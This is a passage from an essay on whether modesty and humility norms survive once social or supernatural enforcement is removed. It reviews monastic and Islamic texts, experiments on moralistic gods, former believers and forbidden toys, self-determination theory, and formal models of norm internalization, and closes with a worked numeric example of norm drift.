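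The monastery also did not tolerate pride in useful people. Chapter 57 of the Rule, *Of the Artists of the Monastery*, allows skilled craftsmen to practise their trades with humility. But if a craftsman becomes proud because he seems to be doing the monastery a favour, he must stop that work until he has humbled himself and the abbot tells him to resume. Benedict's monks were to give up the income from his work, whereas Ju/'hoansi villagers kept forgiving their self-centred leader because they wanted his meat.

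In the Rule, Benedict approved of hermits who had first spent a long time in a monastery learning to resist temptation with other monks' support. He condemned monks who lived alone or in twos and threes without that training or any superior, because they called whatever they wanted holy. He evidently expected some people, but not others, to keep behaving well without human supervision. The Rule is a set of instructions, so it doesn't show how many hermits met that expectation.

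Benedict also offered his monks a reward for humility. His chapter on it opens with the promise that whoever humbles himself will be exalted, and it presents humility as the quick way to exaltation in heaven. A monk who humbles himself for that reason still wants to rise. Aquinas answered that God promises a spiritual exaltation, which suits humble people because they despise the earthly kind, but a monk who seeks it is still hoping for a reward. Nietzsche later suspected that Christian humility as a whole came from the same wish to rise.

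### An inner value or a watching God?

Suppose a hermit who has lived alone for ten years still refuses to think himself better than other men. His behaviour would be the same whether he has come to hold humility as a value of his own or believes that God would notice if he stopped.

Religious tests of sincerity remove only the human audience, so they don't settle whether humility outlasts enforcement. Bachye, in *The Duties of the Heart* (1909 translation), asked for humility "both in what is seen and in what is secret". In Ghazzali's fifth test, a man who wants fine clothes when he goes out among people is showing off, and one who likes them when he is alone is proud. The test separates vanity from pride, but a man who dresses plainly when alone may still do so because he believes God is watching.

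For such a believer, enforcement cannot end in two of the three ways, because he is always observed and no amount of power can protect him from punishment. It can end only if he stops believing in God or stops caring what God thinks.

Experiments have tested whether people behave better when they believe in a god who watches and punishes, though none of the main ones measured modesty. *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (Purzycki et al., 2016) reports an experiment with 591 people in eight communities, whose religions included Christianity, Hinduism and forms of ancestor worship. Each player had 30 coins, two cups and a die with sides of two colours. For each coin, the player silently chose a cup and then rolled the die. One colour meant that the coin should go in the chosen cup, and the other meant that it should go in the other cup. In one version,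 one cup was for the player and the other for a distant stranger of the same religion. In another, one cup was for that stranger and the other for someone in the player's own community.

Only the player knew which cup he had in mind, so nobody could catch him cheating on a particular roll. But honest players would put about 15 coins in each cup on average, so the researchers could detect bias across a group. The more people rated their god as moralistic, knowledgeable and punishing, the more money they allocated to the distant stranger. Belief in a god who gives rewards could not explain this, according to UBC's summary, *Benjamin Grant Purzycki & CERC in Nature*.

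Lang and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, extended the research to 2,228 people. They used the same kind of dice game and a dictator game, in which the player decides how to divide some money. People who saw their gods as more watchful and punitive again favoured their local group less in the dice game, and shared more with distant members of their own religion in the dictator game. How they treated people of other religions varied from place to place.

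These results suggest that some of what looks like private virtue depends on belief in supernatural monitoring. If fairness were purely a personal value, it is not obvious why it should vary with how watchful people believe God to be. However, the players brought their own beliefs to the games, so people who already cared about fairness may have been more inclined to imagine a God who cares about it too. Benedict's decision to start with fear fits the finding about punishment, but the games don't show whether fear later gives way to delight in virtue. They also don't show that belief in a watching God makes anyone modest, since a player can treat a stranger fairly and still be proud of his own honesty.

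### People who stop believing

Former believers provide a better test because people who no longer believe in God have no reason to fear that God is watching. If they keep their former religion's values, that fear can't be the whole explanation.

*Religious Residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) used surveys from several countries to compare current believers, former believers and people who had never been religious. Former believers thought, felt and behaved differently from both other groups, and often fell between them. In the largest study, with more than 31,000 participants, former believers were still relatively likely to do things like volunteering. The researchers call this lingering influence religious residue. *Religious Identity and Morality* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) also found residue in moral concerns such as loyalty and purity, but former believers'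 morality came to look less religious over time.

Humility was not a main outcome of either study. A former believer might stay helpful but become less modest, especially after joining friends who are proud of having seen through religion. Modesty might also last, because someone raised to dislike boasting may still find it distasteful without ever connecting it with God.

The comparison has problems even for volunteering. People who leave a religion may have been less devout than those who stay, so the two groups may have differed before anyone left. Former believers also grew up in different families from people who were never religious, and might have been more helpful anyway. Following the same people over time partly solves the first problem but doesn't account for social enforcement, since someone who has stopped believing may still have dinner with churchgoing parents every Sunday.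 A more convincing study would measure modesty before and after people lost their faith, ask acquaintances as well as the people themselves, and look separately at those who had also left the religious community.

### Do believers think less of themselves?

Believers may have less humility to lose than their religious texts suggest. In *Christian Self-Enhancement*, Gebauer, Sedikides and Schrade (2017) found that Christianity's teaching against pride does not weaken people's common tendency to overrate themselves on whatever they care about most. In their first two studies, with 2,118 participants, Christians rated themselves as better than average at keeping biblical commandments about faith and communion (care for other people), and did so more strongly than nonbelievers.

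Some of this could be accurate, since a Christian who thinks he is better than the average person at keeping commandments about worship is probably right. Another group of studies, with 1,779 participants, avoided this problem by measuring overclaiming, in which people claim to know about things the researchers have made up. Such claims can't be accurate, and Christians made more of them than nonbelievers did about Christianity and about communion. In a last group, with 1,956 participants, Christians scored higher on communal narcissism, a grandiose view of one's own kindness and helpfulness. They did not show the same excess in areas like competence, which matter about equally to believers and nonbelievers.

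This is more direct evidence on belief modesty than the dice games or the studies of former believers provide. It also comes from questionnaires, on which people held to a humility norm might be expected to play down their virtues. Gebauer and his co-authors conclude that Christianity does not quiet the ego. That seems right about how the ordinary Christians they studied judged their own goodness. The studies leave open whether a discipline like Benedict's works better, since few of the participants can have spent a year under an elder who watched how they bore shame. They also compared people who were already Christians with people who weren't, so they can't show how the Christians would have rated themselves without the teaching.

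Ghazzali listed learning and worship first among the causes of pride, and warned that a devout man easily comes to think that he alone is saved. He told of Huzaifa, a companion of Muhammad, who asked his congregation after prayers one day to find someone else to lead them, because it had occurred to him while leading that none of them was better than he was.

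## How an enforced norm becomes a personal value

Huzaifa stepped down from leading prayers because of a thought that nobody in his congregation could have known about, so nobody could have made him do it. Children first learn restraint from other people's reactions. When a boy boasts, others laugh at him or scold him, and he boasts less while they are around. Psychologists have studied how people go from obeying a rule under supervision to applying it to themselves, but most of their experiments concern toys, chores and political opinions. In most research on modesty itself, children judge characters in stories.

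*How we learn social norms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three stages. During pre-learning, a newcomer watches what people do and how they treat anyone who doesn't, and makes a first guess at the rule. During reinforcement learning, he acts on his guess and sees how people respond. The gap between the response he expected and the one he gets is a prediction error, and he revises his guess until the errors are small. The last stage is internalization, after which he follows the rule even when the people around him break it.

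Suppose a student who grew up attributing every success to luck moves to an American university. She watches her classmates accept compliments, tries her usual reply, and gets a puzzled look. After a few more attempts, she starts returning compliments instead, the reply American undergraduates like best. She has learned the local form of display modesty, but this doesn't show whether she would keep it up if nobody reacted.

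The model is much vaguer about internalization than about learning. Zhang and colleagues admit that how people store a norm "remains unclear". They suggest that a person might add it to their personal and moral values, remember it as what the majority does, or keep it as a default for when they are unsure or have no alternative. This is speculation, since they cite no experiment that distinguishes the three possibilities. They also use imaging studies to propose which brain regions support norm learning, such as the ventral striatum, which responds to praise and smiling faces. But their proposed network covers only pre-learning and reinforcement learning, not the stored norm.

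Whether someone stays modest after gaining power would depend largely on how he internalized modesty. If he holds it as a value, he has a reason to keep it. If he sees it as what most people do, he will probably keep it only while he wants to be one of them. If it is just his default behavior, he may drop it the first time he sees a clear advantage in boasting.

Zhang and colleagues expect people to learn norms more readily in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and punish violations harshly, because people there are more watchful and get clearer feedback. That may be true of learning what the rule is, but harsh punishment might not help people internalize it. Under strong pressure, Kelman's seventh-graders conformed most but changed their minds less.

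### From external to integrated motives

Self-determination theory treats internalization as a matter of degree. In *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being* (2000), Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, the psychologists who developed the theory, describe four kinds of motive for doing things that aren't enjoyable in themselves. Under external regulation, a person acts to get a reward or avoid a punishment. Under introjected regulation, he acts to avoid guilt or to feel proud of himself, having taken in the rule without fully accepting it as his own. Under identified regulation, he consciously values what the behaviour is for. Under integrated regulation, he has also reconciled that value with his other values and his view of himself.

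A Ju/'hoansi hunter might call his large kill tiny for different reasons. If his motive is external, he does it because the camp would ridicule him for boasting. If it is introjected, he would be just as modest with a stranger who had never heard of the custom, because boasting would make him feel ashamed. If it is identified, he agrees with Tomazo that pride leads to killing. If it is integrated, he also thinks of the other men as his equals and has no wish for servants, so boasting would conflict with much else he cares about.

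Introjected modesty is peculiar because its reward can be pride. A man may think well of himself for never boasting, and that satisfaction keeps him from boasting. Ghazzali would have called this *ujb*, or self-admiration. This pride quite reliably produces display modesty but works against belief modesty.

The four motives run from least to most internalized, but Ryan and Deci do not claim that everyone passes through them in order. A person can adopt a new rule at any point along the scale, depending on earlier experience and the current situation. In research they review, schoolchildren with more introjected motives for schoolwork tried harder but were more anxious and coped worse with failure. Children with more identified motives enjoyed school more and coped better.

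Deci, Eghrari, Patrick and Leone (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, tried to produce different kinds of internalization in a laboratory. They gave people a dull computer task and varied whether the experimenter explained why it was useful, acknowledged that it was boring, and spoke in a way that left them a choice. Participants who received more of this support were more likely to continue the task later, when they no longer had to. With strong support, the people who continued longest also tended to find the task useful and interesting. With little support, those who continued longest tended to find it less so, which the researchers took as a sign of introjection. So people can keep following an instruction unsupervised even if they don't believe in it.

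If someone stops caring about approval, externally regulated modesty should fail first, at least where approval was the reward, and introjected modesty should fail next. Introjected modesty can easily survive solitude, because the person still criticizes himself when alone. It resembles an internalized social reward (ISR) model, a learned predictor of others' approval that supplies reward when they are absent. But if his guilt still depends on what other people would think, that guilt should weaken once he stops caring what they think. The modesty might still persist for years out of habit, and the theory doesn't predict how long.

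Identified modesty doesn't depend on approval, but it does depend on its reason remaining true. If boasting starts no fights, a hunter who keeps quiet only to keep the peace might give up modesty sooner than one who would feel ashamed to boast. Integrated modesty should last longest, because a person who gave it up would also have to give up several other values. This order is a prediction from the theory, and none of the experiments just described measured modesty.

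### The forbidden robot

A group of experiments in the 1960s suggested that children take a rule more seriously when the punishment for breaking it is milder. *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) describes the earliest of the well-known ones, which involved 22 children of about four at the Harvard Preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter then forbade the child to play with the second favourite and left the room for ten minutes.

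In the mild version, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the forbidden toy. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and none played with the toy in either. After the mild threat, eight children ranked the toy lower than before and four ranked it higher. After the severe threat, none ranked it lower and 14 ranked it higher.

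When the experimenter took the toy away with him without making any threat, seven of 11 children ranked it higher and none ranked it lower. The mild threat changed this usual pattern, and the severe threat did not itself seem to make the toy more attractive.

Aronson and Carlsmith explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict and try to resolve the conflict. A child who leaves an appealing toy alone after a severe threat knows why he did so. After a mild threat, he has a weaker reason, so he justifies leaving the toy alone by deciding that it wasn't very good.

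In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman tested whether such an effect would last and change children's behavior. The psychologist Robert Cialdini gives a full account of the experiment in his book *Influence*. Freedman showed boys in the second to fourth grades an expensive battery-controlled robot and four unexciting toys, including a cheap plastic submarine and a baseball glove without a ball.

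The experimenter told every boy that it was wrong to play with the robot. He warned 22 of them that if they did, he would be very angry and "have to do something about it", and gave another 22 no such warning. Then he left the room for a few minutes and watched through a one-way mirror. In each group, 21 of the 22 boys left the robot alone, so the threat made no difference to obedience at the time.

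About six weeks later, a young woman came to the school and gave the boys a drawing test, one at a time, in the room with the five toys. She never mentioned Freedman, and she told each boy that he could play with any of the toys while she scored his test. Among the boys who played with a toy, 77% of those Freedman had threatened chose the robot, compared with 33% of those he had not threatened.

According to Cialdini, the threatened boys learned only that it was unwise to touch the robot while Freedman might punish them. The others had no obvious outside reason for leaving it alone, so they concluded that they hadn't wanted to play with it, and they still acted on that belief six weeks later. Cialdini advises parents to give a reason just strong enough to get the behaviour they want. If the reason is too weak, the child disobeys and has no restraint to explain to himself.

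The later test removed the threat, but a woman was in the room, and she had given the boy permission. In the terms used for the hunter, the boys were now unpunishable, at least for touching the robot, but they were still observed and presumably still cared what adults thought of them. Some of the threatened boys may also have concluded that Freedman's rule no longer applied. The sample was also small. With at most 22 boys in each group, the difference between 77% and 33% is about ten boys.

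It is also unclear what the boys had internalized. Cialdini says they came to believe that they did not want to play with the robot, which is different from holding a personal norm against playing with it. Aronson and Carlsmith measured only how much children liked a toy. If people internalize modesty in the same way, someone might come to think that admiration is overrated without believing that boasting is wrong. He would then care less about rank, which could be useful in a powerful person, but he wouldn't gain equal regard for others.

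### What replications have found

Mead and Patrick list several other experiments from 1965 to 1970 that found children devalued a forbidden toy after a mild threat but not a severe one. The pattern may depend on age. A textbook page on *psychological reactance*, the tendency to want something more because it is forbidden, describes a 1974 experiment by Allen and Allen. In it, preschoolers came to like a forbidden toy less, but fourth-graders, the same grade as Freedman's oldest boys, came to like it more.

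Nobody seems to have repeated Freedman's experiment on a large scale by modern standards. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the best recent test of dissonance theory, a replication published in 2024 in which laboratories in 19 countries tested almost 5,000 university students. Some were reminded that they were free to refuse, then wrote an essay in favour of raising tuition fees, which they opposed. Others were simply told to write it. A third group freely wrote about something neutral.

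The students who wrote in favour of higher fees moved about one point towards that position on a nine-point scale, whether or not the experimenters had stressed that they were free to choose. Both groups changed more than the students with the neutral topic, and both reported more discomfort and inner conflict. The similar change in the two groups conflicts with dissonance theorists' long-held view that people change their attitudes only if they feel they chose to act against them.

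Critics replied that students who *felt* freer did change more, and that people who constantly "choose" to accept website cookies may not take a reminder of their freedom seriously. *When Replication Fails*, the replicators' response, points out that much earlier research on dissonance used too few participants and lacked open-science safeguards. According to Buttlar and colleagues, the replicators also objected that the critics had thought of these explanations only after seeing the results.

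Writing an essay on tuition fees is very different from leaving a robot alone, so this result doesn't refute Freedman's. It does weaken the usual explanation of his result, which is that a boy who isn't threatened feels he chose to leave the robot alone. Freedman's finding is best treated as suggestive evidence that heavy punishment can interfere with internalization.

### Children alone with a shelf of toys

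In *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001) observed 108 children in Iowa at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months, watching how they obeyed their mothers and then what they did alone. Mothers told them not to touch a shelf of very attractive toys, and at other times asked them to tidy up toys from the floor.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of obedience. In committed compliance, the child takes on the mother's wishes as his own. He looks at the shelf, says "no touch", and turns away by himself. In situational compliance, he cooperates only while she keeps up the pressure. He stops touching the toys when she intervenes, but soon hovers by the shelf again.

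Researchers measured internalization by having the mother repeat her ban and go into the next room for eight minutes. After one minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the forbidden toys, and left. At the two older ages, mothers also left the children to continue tidying up for five minutes.

Children who showed more committed compliance with their mothers behaved better when alone. Of 24 correlations between the two, 12 were statistically significant and positive, the largest .43. Situational compliance had no significant positive correlations with how children behaved when alone, and two significant negative ones. The link with committed compliance remained after the researchers controlled for the child's sex, how forcefully the mother used her power and, for the forbidden toys, how interested the child was in them. Kochanska and Aksan likewise found in *A Longitudinal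 Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* that committed but not situational compliance in toddlers predicted internalization at preschool age.

Children's willingness to obey a ban only weakly predicted their willingness to tidy up. They also found bans much easier. By 45 months they showed committed compliance in 85% of the observed intervals involving the forbidden toys, but in only 29% of those spent tidying. More fearful children obeyed bans more willingly but were no more willing to tidy up. Display modesty mostly requires holding back, so if it works like the ban on toys, children may learn it fairly easily, and timid children most easily. Equal regard often requires doing something tedious, such as listening patiently to someone boring, and a child who has learned not to boast may be no better at that.

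These results do not show that committed compliance causes internalization. Kochanska and colleagues also measured effortful control, the ability to suppress an impulse, and found that children with more of it showed more committed compliance with bans. Their main analysis did not adjust for effortful control, so some children may have left the toys alone in both situations because they were good at restraining themselves. A child may also eagerly adopt his mother's wishes because she is his mother, which is closer to what Kelman called identification than to internalization. At 33 months, committed compliance with the mother correlated only modestly (.23) with willing cooperation with the experimenter.

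Mothers who used more force generally had children who complied less willingly and internalized rules less. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, conclude from a wider body of research that children cooperate more willingly when parents are responsive and explain their rules instead of relying on power. This agrees with Freedman's result, though easygoing children may also give their parents less reason to be harsh.

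In *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, Kochanska tested whether children who obey willingly come to see themselves as good, and then behave well because of it. The results supported this for boys but not for girls. If modesty developed the same way, a boy would stop boasting because he had come to think well of his own character.

In all these studies the mother was behind a door and would soon be back. As far as the children knew, no one was watching, but they could still be punished, and three-year-olds care about their mothers.

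### How children learn to be modest

In at least some places, children learn early that a modest answer can be better than a true one. In *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling*, Kang Lee and colleagues (1997) told stories to children aged 7, 9 and 11. In each story, a character did something good or bad on purpose, then either told the truth or lied when a teacher asked who had done it. The children judged both the deed and the answer.

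Chinese and Canadian children both approved of owning up to a bad deed and disapproved of lying about it. But Chinese children thought less of a character who truthfully took credit for a good deed than Canadian children did, and more of one who falsely denied doing it. This difference grew with age. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the emphasis on modesty and self-effacement in Chinese culture, and the age trend fits a norm that children pick up gradually. A greater tolerance of lying in general wouldn't explain the difference, because the Chinese children would then have excused lies about bad deeds too.

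The study shows that the children knew the norm and would judge others by it, but it can't show that a child who had secretly done a good deed would want to keep it secret. A character who denies a good deed to a teacher may hope that she will find out anyway. The norm in the stories also covers only display modesty, since the character knows what he did.

In *The development of an understanding of modesty* (2000), Robin Banerjee found that children in Britain increasingly preferred modest replies to praise over boastful ones from about the age of eight, and that they explained this preference by how the listener would judge the speaker. In *Children's understanding of modesty in front of peer and adult audiences* (2007), Dawn Watling and Banerjee varied the listener and found that children come to see modesty as more appropriate in front of other children than in front of adults.

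That looks like external regulation, since the children explained modesty by its effect on an audience and adjusted it to suit that audience. But a considerate child would also be more modest with classmates than with a teacher, because a classmate who did badly in a test may feel hurt by someone else's boast, while a teacher probably won't. These studies don't separate consideration from self-interest. They do suggest that many children understand modesty as a way to manage impressions before they could have had much chance to make it a value of their own.

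### Obligation without a wish for approval

An adult may feel that he ought to be modest without wanting approval or having thought about whether boasting is wrong. In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) call this kind of feeling a sense of should, which they define as a felt obligation to do what others expect without seeking a reward. It differs from reputation-seeking, in which a person wants praise or fears blame, and from moral obligation, in which a person follows a personal value even against others' expectations.

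They take the distinction between obligation and reputation-seeking from Adam Smith, who thought that people want approval but also have a "desire of being what ought to be approved of". They argue that approval can't explain all conformity, because nonconformists are often popular and people follow customs that hardly anyone enforces, such as waiting until the end of a lecture to go to the restroom.

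In their account, the brain constantly predicts what will happen, and learning from wrong predictions takes energy. Other people are a large part of what a person has to predict, and they are more predictable when he behaves as they expect. He therefore learns to feel anxious at the prospect of surprising them, and experiences this anxiety as obligation. A hunter who walked into camp shouting about the giraffe he had killed would feel uneasy even if he didn't care whether anyone liked him.

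This theory has a mathematical model, but nobody has tested it on modesty. The hunter's unease could equally be introjected guilt left over from years of ridicule. A sense of should and reputation-seeking would lead to different behaviour when people expect something they disapprove of. If voters expect a politician to boast but dislike him for it, a sense of should would push him to boast, while reputation-seeking would push him not to.

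If Theriault and colleagues are right, not caring what others think can mean either not wanting their approval or not feeling bound by their expectations. Someone who lost only the wish for approval could stay modest. To stop feeling bound by expectations, he would also have to stop minding whether other people became unpredictable. Power might bring this about, since a ruler with guards has less to fear from unpredictable people.

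Modesty that rests on other people's expectations changes when those expectations change. If followers come to expect a chief to take the best meat and sit above everyone else, a chief with only a "sense of should" would feel uneasy taking an ordinary share. He would need a personal norm of modesty to take one anyway.

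## Formal models of a norm after its enforcers leave

A chief with a personal norm of modesty might still take an ordinary share of the meat after twenty years in power, or his norm might have faded by then. Changes over that long a period are hard to observe, but mathematical models and simulations can at least show which assumptions make a norm last and which make it fade. Most of the models below concern cooperation, such as working on a shared project. None deals with modesty, so applying them to humility norms takes some interpretation.

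### Why internalize a norm at all?

It is puzzling that people evolved to internalize norms, because someone who follows a norm only when it benefits them should do better than someone who always follows it. Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, answers that people pursue what they want rather than reproductive success itself, and that evolution fitted those wants to past conditions. Once culture began to change people's surroundings quickly, genes could not keep up, and people who could take on new wants from their parents and neighbours did better. Someone without this capacity would not have wanted to copy others' useful habits, such as hygiene or planning ahead, even though they could have.

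In Gintis's model, a gene lets people internalize norms but puts its carriers at some disadvantage. If a useful norm's benefit to them outweighs that disadvantage, a population in which everyone has both the gene and the norm is stable. The gene works for any norm, so a norm that helps the group but harms its followers can "hitchhike" on the useful ones.

A norm that reduces its followers' fitness lasts only if people keep passing it on. Let s be the fraction of fitness lost, and let g be how strongly people other than parents transmit the norm, through means such as gossip, shunning, ritual and school. The norm is stable if g is greater than s. If people also copy anyone who is doing better than they are, the strength of that copying must stay below (g − s)/(1 − g). With s at 0.05 and g at 0.3, the norm is stable up to a copying strength of about 0.36. If g falls to 0.1, the limit is less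 than 0.06.

A humility norm could help or harm its followers, depending on who enforces it. In a camp that ridicules overbearing men and occasionally kills them, modesty probably benefits the modest. Where boasters get rich, modesty is a disadvantage, and the loss of social pressure that made it one also lowers g. Gintis's model then implies that the norm will fade over generations. The model is less informative about a single lifetime, because adults in it give up a norm only when they copy someone more successful.

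Boehm's theory of conscience is closer to the subject of humility. In *The Moral Consequences of Social Selection*, he proposes that prehistoric bands used capital punishment mainly against intimidating, selfish bullies, and that this changed human nature. In the Smithsonian Magazine interview *How Humans Became Moral Beings*, he says that people who couldn't control their "alpha tendencies" were killed or driven out, so self-control spread, and "self-control translates into conscience". He thinks this probably took longer than the thousand generations, or 25,000 years, a simpler trait might need.

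This explains why people can restrain themselves, but it explains less well why they would continue once they are safe from punishment. A man who behaved modestly until he had bodyguards, and then took whatever he wanted, would also have escaped punishment. Conscience has an advantage over such calculation mainly if people often misjudge when they are safe.

Enforcement may also have helped humans evolve the capacity to internalize norms. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated groups whose members could contribute to a joint effort and punish those who didn't. The capacity evolved under many conditions, but much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders. Promoting only the joint effort was not effective. Most agents ended up with a moderate capacity, though some runs also produced a few who would make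 extreme sacrifices for the group and a few who were immune to norms.

Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, repeated the simulation with 121 combinations of the values the norm placed on contributing and punishing. When the norm mainly valued punishing, agents' sensitivity to it evolved to between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and over 80% of them contributed. When contributing had the highest possible value and punishing had half that, only about 3% contributed. Agents sensitive to that norm probably contributed so readily that the free riders around them left more descendants.

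The Ju/'hoansi norm resembles the kind that did well in these simulations, since it calls for successful hunters to be modest and for others to insult them.

### When half of all acts go unseen

In Gavrilets and Richerson's simulation, every free rider could be punished, but in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021), about half of all actions go unobserved. Agents know how likely others are to see what they do, and those caught free riding lose their share of the benefits. Some agents are internalizers, who do what most of their group does even when it leaves them worse off.

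Internalizers never became common, averaging between almost none and a third of the population depending on the conditions, and they didn't necessarily cooperate more than other agents. Yet they could substantially raise cooperation among everyone else, most of all when they were about 10% of the population. Groups with many internalizers went to extremes of cooperation or free riding, which gave cooperative groups a bigger advantage over the rest. Internalizers also helped start spells of cooperation when there was very little of it, and helped prolong them.

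A few people who stay modest in private might similarly help keep a whole camp modest. But an internalizer in this model follows the majority, so he behaves more like someone who identifies with his group than someone with a personal norm. The model therefore can't represent one modest person among many boasters, which is the case that matters most for someone who has outgrown his group's control.

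### Norms among agents who fight for rank

People under a humility norm may still compete for rank. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, simulated agents who start with equal rank and almost no sensitivity to a norm of contributing to joint work. Each round, group members decide whether to contribute, divide the proceeds equally, and then fight in pairs over their shares. The higher-ranked fighter wins 90% of the time. The winner takes the loser's share and moves up a rank, while the loser moves down. Successful agents have more offspring, and productive groups are more likely to found new ones.

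The fights turned equals into a hierarchy in every version. When ranks had no upper or lower limit, early winners kept winning, agents rarely changed rank, and very little internalization evolved. In groups of eight, about half the agents contributed. These were mostly low-ranked agents with no better way to earn anything, while the agents above them contributed nothing and took the proceeds.

With limits on rank, agents moved up and down much more. Sensitivity to the norm rose to about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and between 70% and 90% of agents contributed. Internalization also evolved in small groups when an agent's rank faded over time unless it kept winning, but internalization was weaker in groups of 24.

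Lozano and colleagues attribute the difference to this mobility. Agents near the bottom have reason to contribute, and when everyone spends some time there, more of them benefit from sensitivity to the norm. High-ranked agents also don't get so far ahead that their offspring take over. On this account, a norm of contributing does best where the people on top are likely to lose their rank, unlike a ruler whose position is secure.

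In the model, power can also change behaviour without changing values. Each agent multiplies its expected material payoff by a factor that rises with rank, because a low-ranked agent expects to lose some of what it earns. With limited ranks in a group of eight, the factor is 0.5 at the bottom and 0.98 at the top. An agent at the top therefore gives material gain almost twice as much weight, relative to the norm, as an equally norm-sensitive agent at the bottom. The researchers assumed this effect, so the simulation is not evidence that it happens in people.

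In this model, an agent that has internalized the norm contributes to the joint work and then fights its neighbour for the neighbour's share, so it cooperates without being indifferent to rank or giving others equal regard.

### Gavrilets's five motives

In the simulations just described, an agent's sensitivity to norms stays fixed for life. Many older models also fix each person's private opinion of a norm, and in some of these a norm can thrive with little private support. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, describe one such model, by Centola and colleagues, in which people secretly dislike a norm but publicly punish violations because others pressure them to. Converting these false enforcers into true believers can make the norm collapse, probably because true believers in the model punish only when they see enough violations to make it worthwhile, so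 they stop punishing once everyone complies. A town like Jante could thus enforce modesty energetically even if hardly anyone there believed in it.

To follow one person's norm after enforcement ends, a model has to let the norm itself change. Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, built one that does. It starts from this utility function:

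u = A₀π(x, x̃) − ½A₁(x − y)² − ½A₂(x − ỹ)² − ½A₃(x − x̃)² − ½A₄(x − G)²

Here u is the satisfaction that a person expects from an action x, and he chooses the x that makes u largest. The other symbols are:

- π is his material payoff, which depends on his own action and on x̃, what he expects his peers to do.
- y is his personal norm, the action he himself thinks is right.
- ỹ is what he believes his peers think he should do.
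- G is the action that an outside authority promotes, such as a church or a government.
- A₀ is the weight he gives to material payoff, A₁ to his personal norm, A₂ to his peers' disapproval, A₃ to doing what they do, and A₄ to obeying the authority.

Because the differences are squared, the penalty for departing from a norm is small at first and grows faster than the departure itself. In *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024) use the same function without the factors of one half, which only changes the scale of the weights. They also argue that evolution should favour a personal norm equal to the action that would work best if everyone took it. For self-praise, the best amount is plausibly zero, since rank is relative and nobody gets ahead if everyone boasts equally.

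After acting, the person revises his personal norm by this rule:

y′ = y + α₁(x − y) + β₁(X − y) + γ₁(G − y)

The new norm is y′, and X is the average action he sees among his peers. The coefficient α₁ measures how far he adjusts his norm to justify what he has just done, which is the effect of cognitive dissonance, as in the forbidden-toy experiments. β₁ measures how far he moves it towards his peers' behaviour, and γ₁ measures how far he moves it towards the authority's standard. Similar rules update ỹ and x̃, partly because people assume that others think as they do.

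Without an authority, average behaviour in Gavrilets's simulated groups drifts towards whatever benefits individuals most, and their personal norms follow. He concludes that people tend to internalize ideas that benefit them materially. Stronger normative motives make people more alike and slow the drift but don't stop it, because the peers whose opinions matter are drifting too.

If that is right, a group's disapproval can't preserve a humility norm indefinitely unless the boaster also loses something material, such as his share of the meat. The alternative is an authority whose standard doesn't drift. In some versions of the model, people under such an authority internalize norms that go against their material interests. The authority's standard, G, is a constant, which suits a written text like Benedict's Rule better than the opinions of a camp.

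Authority can also backfire. In a simulation where agents drew on a shared resource, urging them to take less made them take more, because each expected the others to hold back and took advantage. Praising modesty might similarly encourage boasting where a boaster gains most from being the only one.

Gavrilets and colleagues report that the model fitted data from a long experiment in which participants shared a common resource, both with and without messages promoting the good of the group.

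### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from Gavrilets. Let x be self-elevation, anything from boasting to claiming privileges, with 0 for none. Suppose each unit brings the person one unit of benefit, so A₀π = x. His own norm has weight 1 (A₁ = 1), and the two peer motives together have weight 3 (A₂ + A₃ = 3). There is no authority. His norm and his peers' expectations all start at 0.

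His utility is then u = x − ½x² − (3/2)x², or x − 2x². It is greatest where its slope, 1 − 4x, is zero, so he chooses x = 0.25. He elevates himself a little, and his own norm and his peers together keep him from going further.

Without the peer terms, his utility becomes x − ½(x − y)², and his best choice is always one unit above his norm. With the norm at 0, he chooses x = 1, four times as much as before. If α₁ is 0.1 and his peers no longer influence his norm, the norm moves a tenth of the way towards his behaviour at each step, which is always 0.1 because his behaviour stays one unit ahead. After 50 steps the norm is 5 and he chooses x = 6. He may never notice a large lapse, since at every step he does only slightly more than he already thinks is right.

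If self-elevation brings him no benefit, he has no reason to go above his norm, so he chooses x = 0. Because his behaviour matches his norm, the norm stays at 0 however long his peers are gone. The table compares these cases with some variations, all starting from a norm of 0.

| Situation | First action | Norm after 50 steps | Action after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers keep enforcing and still expect 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
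| Peers gone | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Peers gone, self-elevation pays nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peers gone, own norm weighs ten times as much | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Disapproval has no force, but he still learns values from modest peers (β₁ = 0.1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If a powerful person gives his own norm ten times the weight, his drift away from modesty slows but doesn't stop. Modest peers can stop it even if he doesn't mind their disapproval, as long as he still gets some of his ideas about right and wrong from what they do. Keeping ordinary friends might therefore help him stay more modest.

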